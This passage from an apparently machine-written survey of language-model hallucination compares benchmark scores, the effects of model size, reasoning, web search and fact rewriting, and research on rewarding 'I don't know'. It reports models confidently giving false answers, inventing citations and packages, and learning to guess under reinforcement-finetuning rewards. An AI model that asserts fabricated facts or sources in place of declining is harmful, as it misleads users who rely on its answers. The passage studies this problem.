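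The evidence from inside the models links these errors to training only indirectly. Whatever the weights contribute to an answer comes from training, but *ReDeEP*, *LUMINA* and the study of tables and graphs all examined models that were already trained. None of them varied how often a fact appeared in the training text or trained a model without teacher forcing.

Elchafei and colleagues attribute the higher share of "overridden" facets in HotpotQA to Wikipedia's strong presence in pretraining data, which would make models more confident in their own knowledge. The comparison cannot confirm this, because the two datasets also differ in their subjects, the difficulty of their questions and how the researchers split them into facets. Researchers could test the explanation directly by training copies of a model on text that mentions an invented fact once, ten times or a thousand times. They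 could then put a document with a different answer in the prompt and count how often each copy followed it.

Two results from earlier sections connect grounding failures to training more firmly. McKenna and colleagues found inference errors in which models relied on pretraining text instead of the premise they were given. In the star-graph puzzle, models failed even though the prompt contained every link, and changing the training method largely solved the problem. However, that puzzle is artificial and does not involve a conflict with stored facts.

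Strong models usually follow the text on simple facts, as they did when Hu and colleagues gave them full profiles of the two scientists in each question.

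## Do scale, reasoning and web search remove these causes?

Larger models, reasoning and web search usually reduce hallucination, but the strongest models of October 2026 still hallucinate. Published rates for leading models range from under 1% to more than 70%, mostly because researchers ask different questions and count different things.

### Knowledge and restraint are separate scores

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how many facts a model can recall and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the benchmark, released version 1.1 in October 2026. This version has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and models answer in their own words without web search or other tools.

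The benchmark has three measures. Let C be the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly and W the percentage that it answers wrongly:

- Accuracy is C, so declining to answer earns nothing.
- The net score is C − W, so declining costs nothing and a wrong answer cancels out a right one.
- The hallucination rate is W / (100 − C), the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, including refusals and partly correct answers.

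If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 50% therefore means that 10% of its responses are false, not half.

Different models lead on each measure. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Carbon is second with 11%. The missing figures for two of these models follow from the definitions, with some rounding:

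| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

For every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers than Carbon and about 17 more false ones. Argon is even more cautious than Carbon. Its accuracy must be below 50%, because its net score is outside the top three.

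The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Fable 5.1 learned the answers to half of the questions that it now declines or answers only in part, it would give no more false answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 81%. The same 22 wrong answers would be a larger share of the 27 that were not correct. A model with a very low rate may also know little. On the previous version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined most of the questions.

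Net scores have risen quickly. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 33 in Artificial Analysis' spring 2026 results, and GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in September. Version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so its results are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Models that had memorised the published questions would do worse on the private ones, but across 86 models the average difference was only 0.2 points.

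Kalai and colleagues argue that prominent leaderboards reward guessing. At least one widely followed ranking, however, gives credit for declining to answer, although it gives more for being right. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the company's overall ranking of models, and a low hallucination rate makes up another 5%.

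### Why developers report much lower rates

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. AIGazine reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were incorrect and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These figures are compatible, because a response with seven claims, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being false, would contain an error about 5.5% of the time. Without web browsing, 10.9% of responses contained incorrect information, according to CCStartup (2026).

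Most everyday questions are easier than those in AA-Omniscience, so these figures don't contradict the benchmark. The figures also count only what the model asserts. A model that declined more often would make fewer errors, but the figures would not show how many useful answers it had withheld.

Anthropic tests its models on *100Q-Hard*, an internal set of questions that people wrote to be hard, and classes each answer as correct, unsure or wrong. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that 60.1% of that model's answers were correct and 12.9% were unsure, which leaves 27% wrong. The model's predecessor, Opus 4.6, answered 41% correctly.

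### Long answers with citations

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, tested models in conditions closer to professional use. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, published research, medical guidelines and programming. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model read the conversation and asked a follow-up question, so each conversation had three turns. The instructions required a citation for every factual claim.

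An automatic judge extracted claims from the answers, searched the web and opened the cited sources, including PDFs. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the cited source did not exist or did not fully support it. In one example, a model cited a real paper on the SimpleQA benchmark but wrote that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper states that their answers must not change over time.

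This standard is stricter than checking whether a claim is true, because a true claim with the wrong citation also fails. The judge ignored expressions of uncertainty, so a statement that something could not be confirmed did not affect a model's score. For programming, where citations are less common, the researchers instead counted a whole response as a hallucination if it used a package, function or argument that does not exist.

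Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% across the four subjects, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning had 53.8%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones might have lower rates. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97% of decisions about whether a source existed and 88% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. That check covered only ten responses, so small differences between models mean little.

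In law, research and medicine, hallucinations became more common in later turns. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. On the research questions, DeepSeek's reasoning model later repeated the smallest share of its false references from the first turn (16 of 433, or 3.7%), and GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated the largest (34 of 166, or 20.5%).

A model might cite the same nonexistent paper again even without its first answer in the conversation, so repetition alone does not prove that the first error caused the second. In programming, hallucinations became less common in later turns, apparently because the questions narrowed from building a program to fixing part of it. The user's next question can therefore affect the hallucination rate more than the number of earlier mistakes does.

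### What size improves

Within each model family that Fan and colleagues tested, larger models hallucinated less often. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, all with little or no reasoning. In the Claude 4.5 family, it fell from 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest, to 60.0% for Opus. Models within a family may also differ in their training, so size may not explain the whole improvement.

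Increasing a model's size seems to improve its factual accuracy more than its ability to decline questions it can't answer correctly. Fan and colleagues cite earlier work by Ravichander and colleagues in which larger models generally hallucinated less when they had to answer, but not necessarily when the right response was to refuse. Fable 5.1 also shows this imbalance on AA-Omniscience, where it has the highest accuracy of any model but gives false answers to about two-thirds of the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

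The results for programming languages suggest large models still do worse on less common material. GPT-5 without reasoning invented something in 28.7% of its Python responses, compared with 62.0% for Elixir and 63.3% for Scala, which are much less widely used. Python had the lowest rate in 15 of the 17 configurations. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Pro, which did equally well in R, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning, which did very slightly better in R. The gap was smaller for Opus 4.5, at 20.0% for Python and 23.3% to 30.0% for the other languages.

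This pattern fits the evidence on rare facts, but the researchers did not count how much code in each language the models were trained on. Python's libraries may also be easier to use correctly.

Choosing tokens more randomly made almost no difference. Opus 4.5 had an average rate of 60.0% with greedy decoding and 59.6% with ordinary random sampling. For this benchmark at least, the surveys' disagreement over whether greedy decoding causes or prevents hallucination matters little.

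### Did reasoning training make hallucination worse?

OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, hallucinated more than the older reasoning model o1 on PersonQA, an internal test about public figures. Their system card reports hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for o1. But o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed o3's results to its making more claims overall, both true and false, and said that the smaller o4-mini also has less knowledge of the world.

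The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because o1 could reason too and the models differed in other ways. Reasoning training also need not lead to more guessing. GPT-5-mini, a later reasoning model, declined most of the SimpleQA questions it could not answer, while o4-mini usually guessed.

Fan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by testing the same models with and without reasoning. Reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek V3.2 did not improve; its rate was 75.8% without reasoning and 76.8% with it.

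More reasoning did not always lower the hallucination rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at the low setting, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. But at high effort Opus cited 1,073 different references instead of 734, so its longer answers probably contained more errors in total.

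In programming, reasoning helped the GPT models with the less common languages but hurt them in Python. With reasoning, GPT-5's rate fell from 63.3% to 41.3% in Scala but rose from 28.7% to 34.7% in Python. The gains resemble Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps recall most where recall is weakest, but Fan and colleagues do not explain why reasoning hurt in Python.

These experiments tested the effect of reasoning in models that were already trained. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) studied the effect of the training itself in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained models on mathematics problems with ordinary rewards for correct answers, then gave them problems that lacked necessary information. The training could cut the rate at which the models declined to answer by more than 80%. Reasoning can therefore improve recall, while the rewards used to teach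 it can encourage a model to answer questions that it should decline.

### Rewriting rare facts

If a model fails on a fact because its training text states the fact too rarely or in only one way, rewriting that text should help. Lin, Berges and colleagues tested this in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025). A model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as paraphrasing it, writing questions about it or linking it to other knowledge. It then uses these methods to write new text, on which the researchers train a model.

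They applied this to the Wikipedia articles behind a set of SimpleQA questions. A model with 8 billion parameters then answered 66% of the questions correctly, compared with about 16% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles. On FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports, accuracy was 26%, compared with about 10% after ordinary fine-tuning.

This is good evidence that many errors on rare facts come from how the training text presents them. Both models had access to the same facts, so missing information cannot explain the difference. But the method increases repetition and variety together, so the result doesn't show which matters more.

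Even after this training, the model failed to correctly answer about a third of the SimpleQA questions and three-quarters of the FinanceBench questions. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether it gave false answers to these questions or declined to answer. The method also requires a lot of new text to cover a large body of knowledge. The researchers generated a trillion tokens for a version trained on all of Wikipedia.

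Rewriting documents to teach a model some facts may weaken its knowledge of others. Gu and colleagues found that storing some facts leaves less of a model's limited capacity for others, and Kaplan and colleagues found that learning new facts could damage a model's knowledge of similar old ones. A developer who rewrites the parish history might improve the model's answers about Ada Lindqvist and worsen its answers about other composers. To measure this loss, researchers would have to test the model on facts from documents they had not rewritten. Rewriting also cannot supply a birthplace that no document contains.

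### Rewarding "I don't know"

Song and colleagues largely reversed the loss of refusals by making unanswerable problems 10% of the training set and rewarding the model for saying it did not know the answer to them. The model then declined such problems much more often, with little loss of accuracy on solvable ones. This supports the claim that rewards can cause guessing, because the model's behaviour changed when the researchers changed what the training rewarded.

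A model that learns to be cautious is likely to lose more correct answers on factual questions than on mathematics problems. An unanswerable mathematics problem has a flaw in its text, such as a missing price. "Where was Ada Lindqvist born?" looks the same whether or not the model has stored the answer, so a cautious model will also withhold some answers it could have given correctly. In the fine-tuning experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, "I don't know" labels prevented about five wrong answers for each correct one lost.

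The same trade-off appears in commercial models. Anthropic reports that, without tools, Claude Mythos 5.1 declines to answer less often than Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower, though the difference is within the margin of error. If right and wrong answers count equally, the extra answers did not improve the result. A user who can easily check the answers might still prefer Mythos 5.1.

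Models decline to answer most readily when they have never encountered the subject. Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions, some about real but obscure artworks and research papers and others about invented ones. For example, they asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar, and for the gallery that represents the nonexistent "Fragments of the Lost Meridian". The models usually did better on questions about the invented items because they were more likely to decline.

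Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training text, enough to prompt a guess but too little for a correct answer. This fits the experiments in which a familiar name suppressed refusal. It also means a test that uses only invented names can make a model look more cautious than it is with obscure facts.

GPT-5.2 declined to answer considerably more often with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure items, while DeepSeek's models declined less often with reasoning. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier found that reasoning reduces abstention, but the effect evidently depends on the model.

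### Giving the model a search engine

Web search removes most errors on short questions with well-documented answers. Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA. About 3% of the benchmark's own answers may be wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

Search helped less on the longer questions in HalluHard. The table shows hallucination rates without search and then with it:

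| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

On average, web search halved Opus 4.5's hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But with search, Opus did slightly worse in programming and GPT-5.2 on legal cases. The rates cover only the claims the models made, so they don't show whether search also led the models to leave out correct information.

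On the research questions, web search made models less likely to cite a source that did not exist or did not match the citation. The share of claims with this error fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The models were much less successful at reporting what the sources contained. Even with search, the cited source did not support 29.5% of Opus 4.5's claims and 51.6% of GPT-5.2's.

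Some of these remaining errors are retrieval failures. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so a model might have received only a paper's title and summary. Opus cited encyclopaedias and similar pages more often, while GPT-5.2 found more research papers, which probably explains part of the difference between them. Other errors may be grounding failures, but Fan and colleagues did not separate the two. Repeating the questions with the full text of each cited paper in the prompt would show how many errors remain without retrieval failures.

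Google's FACTS benchmarks also suggest that search is most useful to models that answer few questions correctly from memory. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6% for accuracy without search and 73.2% with it. GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% and 83.8%. However, the questions were different in the two tests, so the differences do not measure the effect of search itself. Opus's low score without search may also be partly due to caution, since declining to answer earns no credit for accuracy.
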